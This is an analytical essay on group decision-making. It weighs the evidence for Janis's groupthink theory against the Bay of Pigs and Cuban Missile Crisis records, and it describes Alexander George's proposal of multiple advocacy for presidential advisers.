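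These conditions make members seek agreement, which shows in eight symptoms. The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides. It considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, doesn't re-examine its preferred choice or the options it has rejected, searches poorly for information, is selective in what it takes in, and makes no contingency plans. These defects make the decision unlikely to succeed.

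The eight symptoms match the Bay of Pigs unevenly.

| Symptom | Evidence from the case | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told Kennedy that the prospects were better than before the agency's successful coup in Guatemala. | Kennedy kept asking what would happen if the landing failed, and insisted on being able to cancel it. |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Fulbright's moral objections moved almost nobody in the room. | People can ignore a moral argument without thinking themselves moral. |
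| Collective rationalization | Officials went on hoping to hide the American role after the press had exposed it. | Gray's notes of 6 April show Kennedy accepting that others would accuse the United States anyway. |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Planners dismissed Castro's jet trainers, which then did terrible damage. | Bissell argued for haste precisely because Castro was growing stronger. |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger kept quiet in meetings, and the chiefs muted their doubts. | They held back because of their rank and role, with no sign that loyalty to friends came into it. |
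| Illusion of unanimity | Nobody is known for certain to have voted no on 4 April, though several claimed doubts later. | Kennedy had known since February that his departments disagreed. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop. | He said so a week after the vote, to someone who had nearly given up. |
| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome facts | Rusk apparently sat on Bowles's memo. | Kennedy had already read similar objections from Fulbright. |

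The evidence on unanimity weakens Janis's account the most. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, Kennedy asked twice in early February whether his departments had settled their differences over Cuba, and wanted to hear about any that remained. On 18 February his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent him two opposing papers, one by Bissell and one by Thomas Mann of the State Department. In the covering note, which the foundation also quotes, Bundy wrote, "Since I think you lean toward Mann's view, I have put Bissell on top." This was fair-minded, and it is hard to reconcile with a group shielding itself from dissent. By 4 April, however, Mann was expressing general approval, according to Gray's notes.

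In those weeks Kennedy mostly heard arguments about the political damage the plan could do. According to the A-Mark Foundation, officials at an interdepartmental meeting on 7 February asked about the uprising and the route to the mountains but never questioned whether the plan was sound. Fulbright, Bowles and Schlesinger all later doubted that it would work, but none of them had any military standing, and the chiefs, who did, had chosen to sound encouraging.

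It is also doubtful that the group was cohesive. On 4 April the administration was less than eleven weeks old, and the men promoting the plan were holdovers from the previous one. Kennedy found Dulles hard to deal with because Dulles was "a legendary figure", which sounds more like deference than closeness.

Janis wrote in 1989 that to identify groupthink, an investigator had to find practically all eight symptoms, not just a few, along with the antecedent conditions and the signs of defective decision-making. The Bay of Pigs, the case that gave him the idea, meets that standard on a generous reading, but a sceptical reader would find perhaps four clear symptoms.

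### Coding history

Janis compared a handful of fiascos with two successes, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after World War II. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the results of later attempts to do this more systematically.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests in 1992, using Janis's seven cases and three more that he had thought promising. For each case, a coder used the account in a particular history book to rank a fixed set of statements about the group by how well each one fit, a method called a Q-sort. The researchers then compared this profile with ideal profiles of groupthink, of other kinds of bad decision-making, and of a vigilant group that weighs its options carefully.

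The profiles matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. They also indicated groupthink in Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany, but not in two failed or costly rescue missions where Janis had suspected it, for the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the American hostages in Iran in 1980. This counts in the method's favor because it shows that the coders didn't label everything that went badly as groupthink.

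Tetlock's team then estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted agreement-seeking, which predicted the symptoms of groupthink, which predicted defects in decision-making. Cohesion and stressful circumstances predicted almost nothing. Ten cases are very few for a model with this many links, and the historians the coders relied on knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that it had worked badly. Similar inferences by the historians may explain some of the agreement between the profiles and Janis's account.

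Clark McCauley had reached a similar result in 1989 by re-examining Janis's descriptions. Every group was cohesive and under threat, including the ones that decided well, so neither condition could explain why others decided badly. Insulation, similarity among members and a leader who promoted a favourite option predicted groupthink better.

McCauley also asked whether members had accepted the group's view or had only gone along with it in public. Janis seems to have meant that they accepted it. McCauley found public compliance in two of the six groupthink decisions he counted, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. If he is right about the Bay of Pigs, a secret ballot on 4 April 1961 might have produced several votes against the plan.

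Another part of the theory, that flawed decision-making leads to worse outcomes, has some support. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises that American presidents had faced, and found that the more defects there were in how a president and his advisers made decisions, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. The finding doesn't show what caused the defects, and Janis had an obvious stake in the result.

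### Friends, strangers and bossy leaders

Researchers can vary cohesion and leadership separately in an experiment, which they can't do with historical cases. Matie Flowers first tried this in 1977. Teams of students, some made up of friends and others of strangers, played school officials deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each student had facts that the others lacked. Flowers trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to invite discussion. Teams whose leaders invited discussion proposed more solutions and brought out more of the facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

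In an experiment by Carrie Leana, teams of students decided the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Teams whose leaders stated a preference early discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's choice, but their members privately agreed with the decision less than members of other teams did. These students acted like yes-men without any of the bonuses in Prendergast's model. Contrary to Janis's view of cohesion, teams that had worked together before censored themselves less than teams that had not.

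Later studies mostly repeat this pattern. Cohesive groups showed less self-censorship in two further experiments. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relation between cohesion and decision quality, though they found hints of harm in large groups held together by personal liking. The results for leaders are more consistent. Four of the five leadership experiments Esser reviews found that directive or power-seeking leaders narrowed the discussion, and the fifth had mixed results. Philip Zimbardo, the Stanford psychologist, told the Yale Alumni Magazine that the key is whether leaders make their position clear before the group deliberates.

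The leadership result has two limits. As Aldag and Fuller point out, a leader who closes off discussion will shorten it almost by definition, so the finding is nearly circular. A shorter discussion also doesn't always lead to a worse decision. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) note in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* that few experiments have produced the bad decisions that are supposed to be the hallmark of groupthink.

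One that did was their own 1992 experiment with two colleagues. They made some groups cohesive by having members wear group labels and talk about what they had in common. They put some groups under threat by warning that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat decided badly, as Janis would predict, but contrary to his theory, so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat. In a follow-up, threatened groups did better when given a distraction to blame for any failure. This suggests that they had decided badly partly because members were protecting their image of the group.

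### Critics, politics and defenders

By 1998 researchers had published fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink, roughly one a year, while textbooks taught it as fact. Aldag and Fuller had complained in 1993 that nobody had tested the full model and that no study's results fully matched it. Most committees try to reach agreement, often rightly, but Aldag and Fuller objected that researchers had mostly studied disasters, without checking how much pressure to agree there was in decisions that went well.

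Fuller and Aldag were blunter in 1998, arguing that groupthink had lasted a quarter of a century with almost no support. In *Groupthink*, Aldag (2022) stands by that verdict and cites a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions. Two results matched what Janis expected, seven were significant in the opposite direction, and fourteen showed no significant effect. Park called the theory partially correct, which Aldag finds hard to believe.

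Aldag also shows that the meaning of "groupthink" shifts when the theory is challenged. Some people use the word for Janis's whole sequence, and others for any excessive wish to agree, which Asch and others had studied long before. Still others apply it to whatever a group did before things went wrong. Under that last definition every failure confirms the theory, which is one reason people have found groupthink in cases as different as the *Challenger* launch and the intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

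Roderick Kramer, a contributor to the anniversary collection that Turner and Pratkanis introduced, disputed Janis's case studies after reexamining the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam with declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis never had. In his reading, Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson each judged their options mainly by the political consequences, rather than being swept along by a close-knit group. Above all, they wanted to avoid losses that would damage their reputations.

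Much in the record suggests that Kennedy weighed the political risks deliberately, and mostly by himself. According to the State Department summary, he dreaded the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles and the charge that he had thrown away the last good chance to remove Castro. Dulles warned him of a "disposal problem" if more than a thousand angry men came back to the United States and talked, and asked whether he would be less anti-communist than Eisenhower. Kennedy told Schlesinger that if he had to get rid of the men, it was "much better to dump them in Cuba". He moved the landing away from Trinidad and cut the air strikes to make the American role less visible.

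But political calculation can't be the whole explanation, because a failed invasion was the worst political outcome. A president thinking only of his reputation had good reason to find out whether the landing would work. Kennedy's fear of cancelling explains why he wanted good news about the plan, but not why the chiefs and the CIA supplied it, or why he still believed the invaders could escape to the mountains. Explaining that requires looking at what his advisers did and didn't tell him.

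Another rereading, *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), proposes a "runaway norm", in which members of a group compete to be toughest on the enemy. That fits Dulles's taunt about Eisenhower better than it fits Kennedy, who spent weeks trying to make the operation smaller. Gleijeses (2009), in *Ships in the Night*, drew on newly declassified documents and interviews and concluded that poor service from Kennedy's young staff was not a sufficient explanation. The two sides also badly misunderstood each other. When Kennedy announced publicly that American forces would not intervene in Cuba under any conditions, the exiles' leaders and their CIA contact admired the statement as a clever deception.

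Defenders of the theory object to the experiments on several grounds. Esser thinks the tests are too strict. He treats groupthink as a syndrome, which a doctor can recognize without finding every symptom, and notes that some symptoms can't appear in some settings. For example, a group with no enemy can't stereotype one. The measurements are also poor. In one commercial questionnaire, the reliability of the scales for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that the questions on a scale are perfectly consistent with each other. With scales this unreliable, neither finding the predicted pattern nor failing to find it proves much. Turner and Pratkanis add that students who have just met, or who merely like each other, may not think of themselves as a group, so most experiments may never have created the kind of cohesion Janis meant.

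These points are reasonable, but Janis himself rejected the looser reading. If a few symptoms are enough to identify groupthink, it is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron accepted that the symptoms of groupthink were real but dropped the special conditions that were supposed to produce them. He argued that the theory had failed its tests because the symptoms are so common. People in ordinary groups will censor themselves, feel falsely unanimous and look down on outsiders, even without a crisis or a deep bond. In Baron's version they need only identify with the group to some degree, sense its norm and feel unsure of their own judgement. This would explain why cohesion makes so little difference in the laboratory, and it fits Asch's experiments, in which students conformed with strangers about the length of a line. It also makes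 groupthink a much less distinctive idea, because symptoms that appear in good committees as well as bad ones can't by themselves explain a fiasco.

Janis's theory also still has support among historians. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls it probably the most relevant theory for diplomatic history.

### Which parts survive

Cohesion is central to Janis's model but has the weakest support of any part of it. Neither the coded cases nor the experiments show that close groups make worse decisions in general, and several experiments found that their members speak more freely. No single study has supported the full chain from antecedents to fiasco. Many of the individual symptoms are real, and self-censorship at the Bay of Pigs is beyond dispute, but they can arise in groups that aren't close.

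The evidence is better for the more mundane items on Janis's list. Groups consider less when a leader pushes a solution early, and they seem to decide worse when nothing obliges them to work through the alternatives. Janis's suggested remedies, which include an impartial leader and separate teams working on the same problem, mostly address these faults. The Bay of Pigs fits this part of the theory fairly well, except that Bissell and Dulles were the ones pushing a solution, and Kennedy had doubts about it. American Heritage's *The Lines of Control Have Been Cut* blames the disaster on Kennedy's decision to scrap Eisenhower's formal staff system in favour of a more spontaneous approach. The old system might not have stopped the invasion, since it had let the CIA turn a guerrilla operation into a landing without asking the president. But under the new one the CIA both designed the plan and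 vouched for it, and the only body with the expertise to contradict the agency thought it would be rude to do so.

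## How Kennedy reorganised his advisers for the Cuban Missile Crisis

On 16 October 1962, eighteen months after the Bay of Pigs, McGeorge Bundy told President Kennedy that a U-2 spy plane had found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, who debated in secret for six days. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Irving Janis thought that largely the same men who had blundered in 1961 decided well this time because they had changed how they worked. He had to rely on memoirs and interviews. Historians now also have minutes and Kennedy's secret recordings, and these support only part of Janis's account.

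### What Kennedy changed

Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that the failed Bay of Pigs invasion soured Kennedy on the CIA and, to a lesser extent, on his military advisers. Before the missile crisis, he had already replaced Allen Dulles with John McCone as CIA director and forced Richard Bissell to resign. According to Steyer and Laroche (2013), in *Book review*, the ExComm was meant to avoid three faults of 1961: trusting experts uncritically, conforming to the president's opinion and letting domestic politics cloud judgement.

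The claim that the advisory group's members ignored rank comes from Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, in which he wrote that "we all spoke as equals" and had no chairman. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) notes that Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put the book together. On the tapes of the meetings, the president chairs and the others mostly address him. The sociologist David Gibson, whose book on the tapes Steyer and Laroche review, found that some members spoke far more than others, but he thinks they were genuinely trying to have an open discussion.

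When the advisers met without the president on 19 October, junior officials could speak up, but rank still mattered. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, took the minutes, which appear in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Although he was one of the more junior people there, Meeker asked who would govern Cuba after an air strike, and whether the United States would be worse off if it was still Castro. After a pause, an assistant secretary of state tried to answer. But when Secretary of State Dean Rusk seemed about to ask Meeker for a legal opinion, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, signalled to Rusk to call on Kennedy's deputy, Nicholas Katzenbach. On his way out, Kennedy told Katzenbach, half joking, "Remember now, you're working for me."

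Documents confirm that outside experts took part. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, attended on 19 October, as did Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. Acheson wanted to bomb the missile sites as soon as possible. Thompson said the navy should wait 24 hours after the announcement before enforcing a blockade, so that Moscow could send instructions to its ships' captains.

Shortly before one o'clock that day, Rusk said that the decision belonged to the president and that the advisers' job was to give him fully worked-out alternatives. One working group, under Alexis Johnson of the State Department, wrote up the blockade. Bundy's rival group, with Acheson, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote up the air strike. McCone declined to join because he thought this unsuitable for someone in charge of intelligence.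 At four o'clock the groups met again to criticise each other's plans. They spent about two hours on the blockade and little more than half an hour on the air strike, so the two plans didn't get equal scrutiny. They changed parts of the blockade plan during the discussion. The Office of the Historian's *October 1962* lists written papers for both options.

Ermarth reports in *Book reviews of Essence of Decision* that Janis also believed the president stayed away from some sessions to avoid intimidating his subordinates. Robert Kennedy also wrote in his memoir that the president missed many meetings. But Sheldon Stern, who was the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library when he became the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes, says in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth* that the president missed meetings only during two brief campaign trips.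 The minutes of 19 October confirm one of these absences, but the president's opinions still reached the meeting. Bundy mentioned having spoken to him that morning, and Robert Kennedy later said with a grin that he had too, "very recently".

Janis described Robert Kennedy and Sorensen as watchdogs whom the president had asked to challenge everyone's proposals. The evidence that the president gave them this role comes from memoirs. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record at least one occasion when Sorensen behaved that way. On 20 October, Taylor and Robert Kennedy both said that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, and Sorensen contradicted them in front of the president. Robert Kennedy also challenged people, but usually to promote a course he favoured.

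### From air strike to blockade

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the group first discussed an air strike backed by landings. He and his boss, Robert McNamara, looked for something milder over lunch. One took the American side and the other the Soviet side, and they arrived at a naval blockade. Gilpatric was speaking years later, but University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* also shows an early preference for force. On that first day, the Joint Chiefs favoured attacking whether or not the missiles were ready to fire.

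By the evening of 18 October the president and his advisers were leaning towards a blockade. The next morning the chiefs agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning, according to *Friday, October 19, 1962*, part of the published presidential recordings. Later that morning Bundy told the other advisers that after a sleepless night he had doubts about a blockade, because it would not remove the missiles and an air strike would. Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor agreed with him. McNamara still preferred a blockade, and George Ball, Rusk's deputy, wavered. Robert Kennedy objected that a surprise attack would remind everyone of Pearl Harbor and that the Soviets needed room to back down.

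Taylor argued that choosing a blockade meant giving up the air strike, because the missiles would be operational within days. That afternoon, as the group discussed the two plans, McNamara and others came to think that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. People who wanted to bomb could therefore accept the blockade as a first step, and by the end of the day Robert Kennedy said he thought the right decision was now pretty clear.

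Kennedy heard the arguments on 20 October and read the plans for a blockade and an air strike. McNamara presented the blockade and volunteered that it would be slow, cause political trouble at home and perhaps make the country look weaker. He also warned that an air strike would destroy at most two thirds of the missiles, kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade and ordered preparations for a strike on the missile sites in case it failed. This was an improvement on April 1961, when he had gone round the table asking for a yes or no on a single plan.

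But both working groups had written plans for using force, and no group was working on private diplomacy. Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, had urged the president in a letter of 18 October to try diplomacy first, since he could still use force if it failed. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, finds no sign that anyone in the ExComm seriously pressed for this. Bohlen had put his case clearly to the president, but nobody seems to have compared his proposal with the two plans for using force.

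### The missiles in Turkey

The United States had fifteen Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, within range of Moscow. Late on 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a letter offering, in effect, to withdraw his missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a different offer that required the Americans to remove the Jupiters.

The ExComm had already discussed such a trade. McNamara had said on 19 and 20 October that the United States would probably have to give up its missiles in Turkey and Italy. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had proposed offering the missiles in Turkey together with the American base at Guantanamo in Cuba. The president sharply rejected giving up the base but was willing to discuss the missiles later.

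On 27 October Kennedy told the ExComm that to any rational person Khrushchev's offer would look like "a very fair trade". Stern, speaking at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), said the president was on one side and everybody else was on the other. In meetings held on and off for about twelve hours, the advisers said that a trade would make the country look weak and damage its alliance with Europe. They were not acting as yes-men, because Kennedy had made his view plain at the start and they kept telling him he was wrong.

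In his memoir, Robert Kennedy credited himself and Sorensen with the idea of ignoring Khrushchev's second offer and accepting the first, later called the Trollope ploy after a plot device in an Anthony Trollope novel. Stern says the president agreed grudgingly because he doubted that Khrushchev could retreat from a public demand. That evening the president invited seven ExComm members to a separate meeting of about twenty minutes. Rusk accepted that the president was determined to give up the Jupiter missiles and suggested requiring the Soviets to keep the deal secret. The others reluctantly agreed. Nobody recorded the meeting, so this account depends on what participants later disclosed.

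Gibson credits the advisers with more influence. In his account, they persuaded Kennedy to officially accept the first offer, while Kennedy privately let Khrushchev know that he would negotiate over the Jupiters. Both accounts can be true if the public reply followed the advisers' wishes and the private one followed the president's.

Robert Kennedy took the private offer to the Soviet ambassador. According to Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, only a handful of officials knew of the deal, and most of the ExComm, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, did not. Bernstein says about half of the top advisers knew. The deal stayed secret for about 25 years. Within hours of the settlement, the president telephoned his three living predecessors and told them that Khrushchev had dropped the demand about Turkey.

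According to Schwarz, Kennedy and others tacitly encouraged people to portray Stevenson as an appeaser for proposing the trade, although Kennedy had secretly made a similar deal himself. An official who saw this and didn't know about the deal would have learned that proposing concessions was wrong and bad for one's career. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have been more flexible over Vietnam if he had known the truth. That is speculation, but hiding the deal certainly left Johnson with a false lesson about toughness.

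### Robert Kennedy's version and the tapes

In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, Stern compares Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* with the tapes of the meetings and finds errors on large and small matters. Robert Kennedy wrote that Rusk frequently couldn't attend, but Rusk was at 19 of the 20 recorded meetings. Robert Kennedy also wrote that the group spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else. He did raise the subject, but Stern says it never dominated the discussion. He also claimed that his brother had ordered the Jupiter missiles out of Turkey before the crisis, but Stern finds no such order.

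The largest correction is that Robert Kennedy argued for an invasion on the first day. His papers contain a remark from that day that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people", which his biographer Arthur Schlesinger took as opposition to force. On the tape, he is complaining that bombing doesn't go far enough. He also suggested staging an incident to justify an invasion, and mentioned the *Maine*, the American battleship whose sinking led to war with Spain in 1898.

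Robert Kennedy had political reasons to present himself differently. In 1964, the White House aide Kenneth O'Donnell read a draft of his account of the crisis and remarked that he thought John Kennedy had been president at the time. Robert Kennedy reportedly answered, "He's not running, and I am."

Stern goes too far in places. He writes that Robert Kennedy accepted the blockade only after the president had announced it on 22 October. But Meeker's minutes show him firmly favouring it as a first step on 19 October, and he said much the same to the president the next day. Stern also rejects the memoir's description of McNamara as the blockade's strongest advocate, although McNamara argued for it at both meetings. These two meetings are documented in written minutes, while Stern relies mainly on the tapes.

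The historian Matthew Hayes reads Robert Kennedy's role more kindly, as pressing his colleagues to consider every alternative. Stern replies that Robert Kennedy kept demanding military action throughout the crisis, which is hard to explain as playing devil's advocate. The afternoon he backed the blockade, he also said that eliminating the Soviet threat now would be better for the group's grandchildren. He seems to have wanted Castro gone and to have accepted the blockade partly because an attack could still follow.

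### How the worst danger dropped out of the talk

Gibson wanted to know how the group settled on a blockade when every option looked bad. He narrowed more than twenty hours of tape to the five hours relevant to three decisions, and studied them using conversation analysis, which examines in detail how people take turns, interrupt and respond to one another.

If a blockade failed, the United States might have to attack, and by then more of the missiles would be operational. Soviet crews could fire any that survived at American cities. Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, argues that Kennedy could choose the blockade because this danger dropped out of his advisers' accounts of what might happen. He names five ways this happened: omission, self-censorship, ambiguation, uptake failure and narrative interdiction.

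A hypothetical adviser explaining the blockade can illustrate all five. In omission, the adviser describes the ships stopping but never mentions the later attack. In self-censorship, the adviser begins to mention operational missiles but breaks off. In ambiguation, the adviser describes the danger vaguely, for instance by saying only that matters will be "more difficult by then". In uptake failure, the adviser names the danger but the next speaker responds to something else, perhaps because two people were talking at once. In narrative interdiction, somebody interrupts before the adviser reaches the danger.

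According to Steyer and Laroche, Gibson found that the group repeatedly returned to each option, telling the story of how it would unfold as if for the first time, and eventually had a version of the blockade that ended tolerably. He calls this "grouptalk", in which people converge on one story and prevent effective objections to it, which can happen without a plot to hide anything. If he is right, some lack of candour may have helped, because advisers who kept the danger fully in mind might have preferred to bomb at once.

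The minutes of 20 October fit this argument poorly, because several people raised the danger of operational missiles with Kennedy at the meeting where he chose the blockade. Kennedy himself pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade. Rusk asked Taylor whether they dared to attack operational missile sites, and Taylor replied that leaving the missiles in place was riskier. Dillon also warned that the Cubans might launch them.

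There is also a simpler explanation for why the danger didn't stop them. The CIA told the same meeting that sixteen missiles were already operational and that crews could fire them about eighteen hours after an order. An immediate air strike would therefore also have hit operational missiles, so the danger was an objection to striking at once as well as to waiting. Gibson could reply that minutes make a conversation look more orderly than it was, and that nobody in these minutes works through how the later attack would affect American cities. That would support a weaker claim, that the group mentioned the danger without dwelling on it.

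Steyer and Laroche also criticise Gibson for building an elaborate theory of how people talk about the future but seldom using it except to identify suppression. They think he finds decisions where nobody visibly made one. For example, the ExComm was still debating which ships to stop when some of them reached the blockade line, and he calls the result "decision-making by indecision". The tapes are also incomplete. The National Security Archive points out that nobody knows who said what at many of the events on McNamara's calendar, and the advisers may have discussed the danger there.

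### What nobody questioned

In a paper for the American Historical Association's 2026 meeting, Qureshi rejects Janis's admiring view of the ExComm because the committee relied on faulty premises. Its members assumed that Khrushchev had sent the missiles as part of a wider move against West Berlin. Qureshi argues that Khrushchev was responding to the American missiles in Turkey and to covert operations against Cuba.

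Much of the evidence supports this criticism. Bernstein finds that no ExComm member suggested the Soviets might be defending Cuba, though some members knew about Operation Mongoose, the secret American campaign of sabotage there. On the first day the president said Khrushchev's move was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, and Bundy reminded him, "Well we did it, Mr. President." Morgan says the Berlin explanation has almost disappeared from the histories, partly because Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, but Bernstein still thinks it possible. Rusk and McCone briefly mentioned that the Soviets were behind in nuclear weapons, but the group argued at length about what to do and said very little about why the missiles were there.

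Qureshi also says that the White House punished Stevenson for favouring a peaceful solution short of a blockade. The smear was real, but Stevenson told the other advisers on 19 and 20 October that he supported the blockade. Unlike most of them, he wanted to offer concessions alongside it.

Warnings had also gone unheeded before the ExComm existed. In *Memorandum for Discussion*, McCone (1962) says he had predicted medium-range missiles in Cuba in at least a dozen reports since early August. Yet no U-2 flew over the island between 29 August and 14 October, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials didn't want to provoke the new Soviet air defences.

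### Janis's remedies

Janis used the missile crisis and the Marshall Plan as models for a list of remedies for groupthink. The missile crisis supports them unevenly.

| Janis's remedy | Support | Evidence from the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every member to voice doubts | Partial | Members disagreed openly, but only memoirs say that Kennedy told them to. |
| Have the leader hold back his own preference | Weak | Advisers quoted him in his absence. On 27 October he stated his view at once, and they still opposed it. |
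| Set up independent groups under different leaders | Partial | Two teams wrote rival plans, but both came from within the ExComm. |
| Split into subgroups, then compare results | Strong | The teams criticised each other's work on 19 October. |
| Let members consult trusted colleagues in their departments | Weak | The group worked in secret, and its own members didn't all learn of the Turkish deal. |
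| Invite outside experts to challenge the group | Partial | Acheson and Thompson took part, but Bohlen's proposal got little attention. |
| Assign a devil's advocate at each meeting | Weak | Meeker noted only that Katzenbach might act as one for Bundy's team. |
| Spend time working out the rival's intentions | Mostly contradicted | Bernstein found the discussion of Soviet motives piecemeal. |
| Hold a second meeting to reconsider a tentative choice | Strong | Bundy reopened the question after his sleepless night, though nobody had planned it that way. |

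### Why it ended better than 1961

The new procedures probably helped the group choose the blockade. The rival teams gave the president two developed plans, and the discussion of them produced the idea of holding the air strike in reserve. But the procedures don't explain the Turkish trade, which Kennedy pursued against the group's advice.

London Review of Books' *And after we've struck Cuba* credits time and the nature of the discussion for the turn away from bombing. If Kennedy had needed to respond on the first day, he might well have ordered an air strike. Yet he had nearly three months to consider the Bay of Pigs and only six days to consider the missiles. Extra time seems to have helped in 1962 because his advisers spent it comparing alternatives, whereas in 1961 they had spent much of it adjusting one plan.

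Kennedy had also changed. In 1961 he had treated the chiefs' muted doubts as approval, and in 1962 he turned down their recommendation of a massive strike. A president who had learned to distrust confident experts might have rejected the strike under almost any committee system. He had adopted the new procedures because of the same experience, so we can't tell from this case alone whether the procedures or his distrust made the difference. Janis himself suggested, almost as an aside according to Ermarth, that the threat of nuclear war might have played a part. That threat gave everyone an unusually good reason to look for flaws in a plan.

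Luck also affected the outcome. Bernstein describes a Soviet submarine captain who apparently came close to using a nuclear torpedo, and an American U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace while fighters with nuclear weapons took off to help it. The American military also test-fired a long-range missile from California, which Soviet observers could have mistaken for the start of an attack. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled these events, and the ExComm did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that they might have used against an invasion. Morgan says the crisis is now seen as a "dangerous draw". If the submarine captain had fired, historians might now cite the same minutes as evidence that the group had talked itself into a blockade.

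## Multiple advocacy: designing a president's advisory system

During the missile crisis, Kennedy got rival plans for a blockade and an air strike because his advisers happened to disagree about them, but he got no plan for diplomacy because none of them was pressing for it. The political scientist Alexander George thought presidents shouldn't have to depend on luck to hear the alternatives. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed multiple advocacy, a standing system in which advocates with comparable resources argue rival options before the president while a neutral official keeps the debate fair.

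Officials in any government disagree, because departments such as State, Defense and the Treasury have different jobs and notice different dangers. A president who dislikes these disputes can have White House staff draw up the options, as Richard Nixon did with Henry Kissinger, or can let the departments bargain and then sign whatever compromise they reach. But White House staff may fail to use what the departments know, and the strongest department can win the bargaining without having the best case. George instead wanted presidents to keep the disagreement and have it refereed.

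### Three conditions and a custodian

For George's design to work, the advocates need comparable resources, the president has to take part, and there must be enough time for debate.

George's list of resources includes expertise, information, analysts, access to the president, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies in Congress or the press. In a debate about selling fighter jets to an ally, for example, the Pentagon might send a general backed by thirty analysts, while the human rights office sends a lawyer who first saw the papers the night before. The president would hear one good argument and one bad one, and might conclude that the better-argued policy was the better policy. Under George's design, someone would lend the lawyer some analysts and allow a week to prepare.

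George suggests that if a leader listens to officials argue and then decides alone, the group might keep the benefits of conflict without having to agree. He cites a 1965 experiment in which Joseph Bower put Harvard business students into 58 three-person committees, some with shared goals and some with conflicting ones. Bower recognised that severe conflict could stop a group from agreeing at all. But his committees had to decide by majority or unanimous vote, so the experiment didn't test George's suggestion.

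George called the referee the custodian-manager and gave the job to the president's national security adviser. The custodian strengthens weak advocates, finds someone to argue for an option nobody likes, opens new channels of information and gets independent people to check a plan's assumptions. George said the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, defend policy in public, guard the president's personal power or carry out decisions. A custodian who favours one option can put its opponent last on the agenda with five minutes to speak, and the president may never notice, while one who has defended a policy on television won't be keen to reopen it.

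McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, tried to keep the president's options open but also had his own opinions. He intervened when supporters of a plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles were pressing Johnson to back it. George found that some accounts say Bundy was protecting Johnson's freedom to choose, while others say he secretly opposed the fleet and had been waiting for the right moment to act. Johnson probably couldn't tell which was true if historians can't.

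### Nine malfunctions

George went through American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation, looking for places where the process had skipped something a careful decision needs. He tried to judge the process separately from how the policy turned out. He found nine malfunctions:

1. The president and the advisers agree too quickly on what the problem is and how to respond.
2. The advisers disagree, but their options don't cover the full range.
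3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option.
4. The advisers settle their differences among themselves and bring the president a unanimous recommendation.
5. The advisers privately agree that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells the president.
6. The president depends on a single channel of information.
7. Only a plan's supporters have examined its key assumptions.
8. The president hears an objection but doesn't ask anyone qualified to look into it.
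9. The advisers' agreement impresses the president, who doesn't find out how firm it is or how they reached it.

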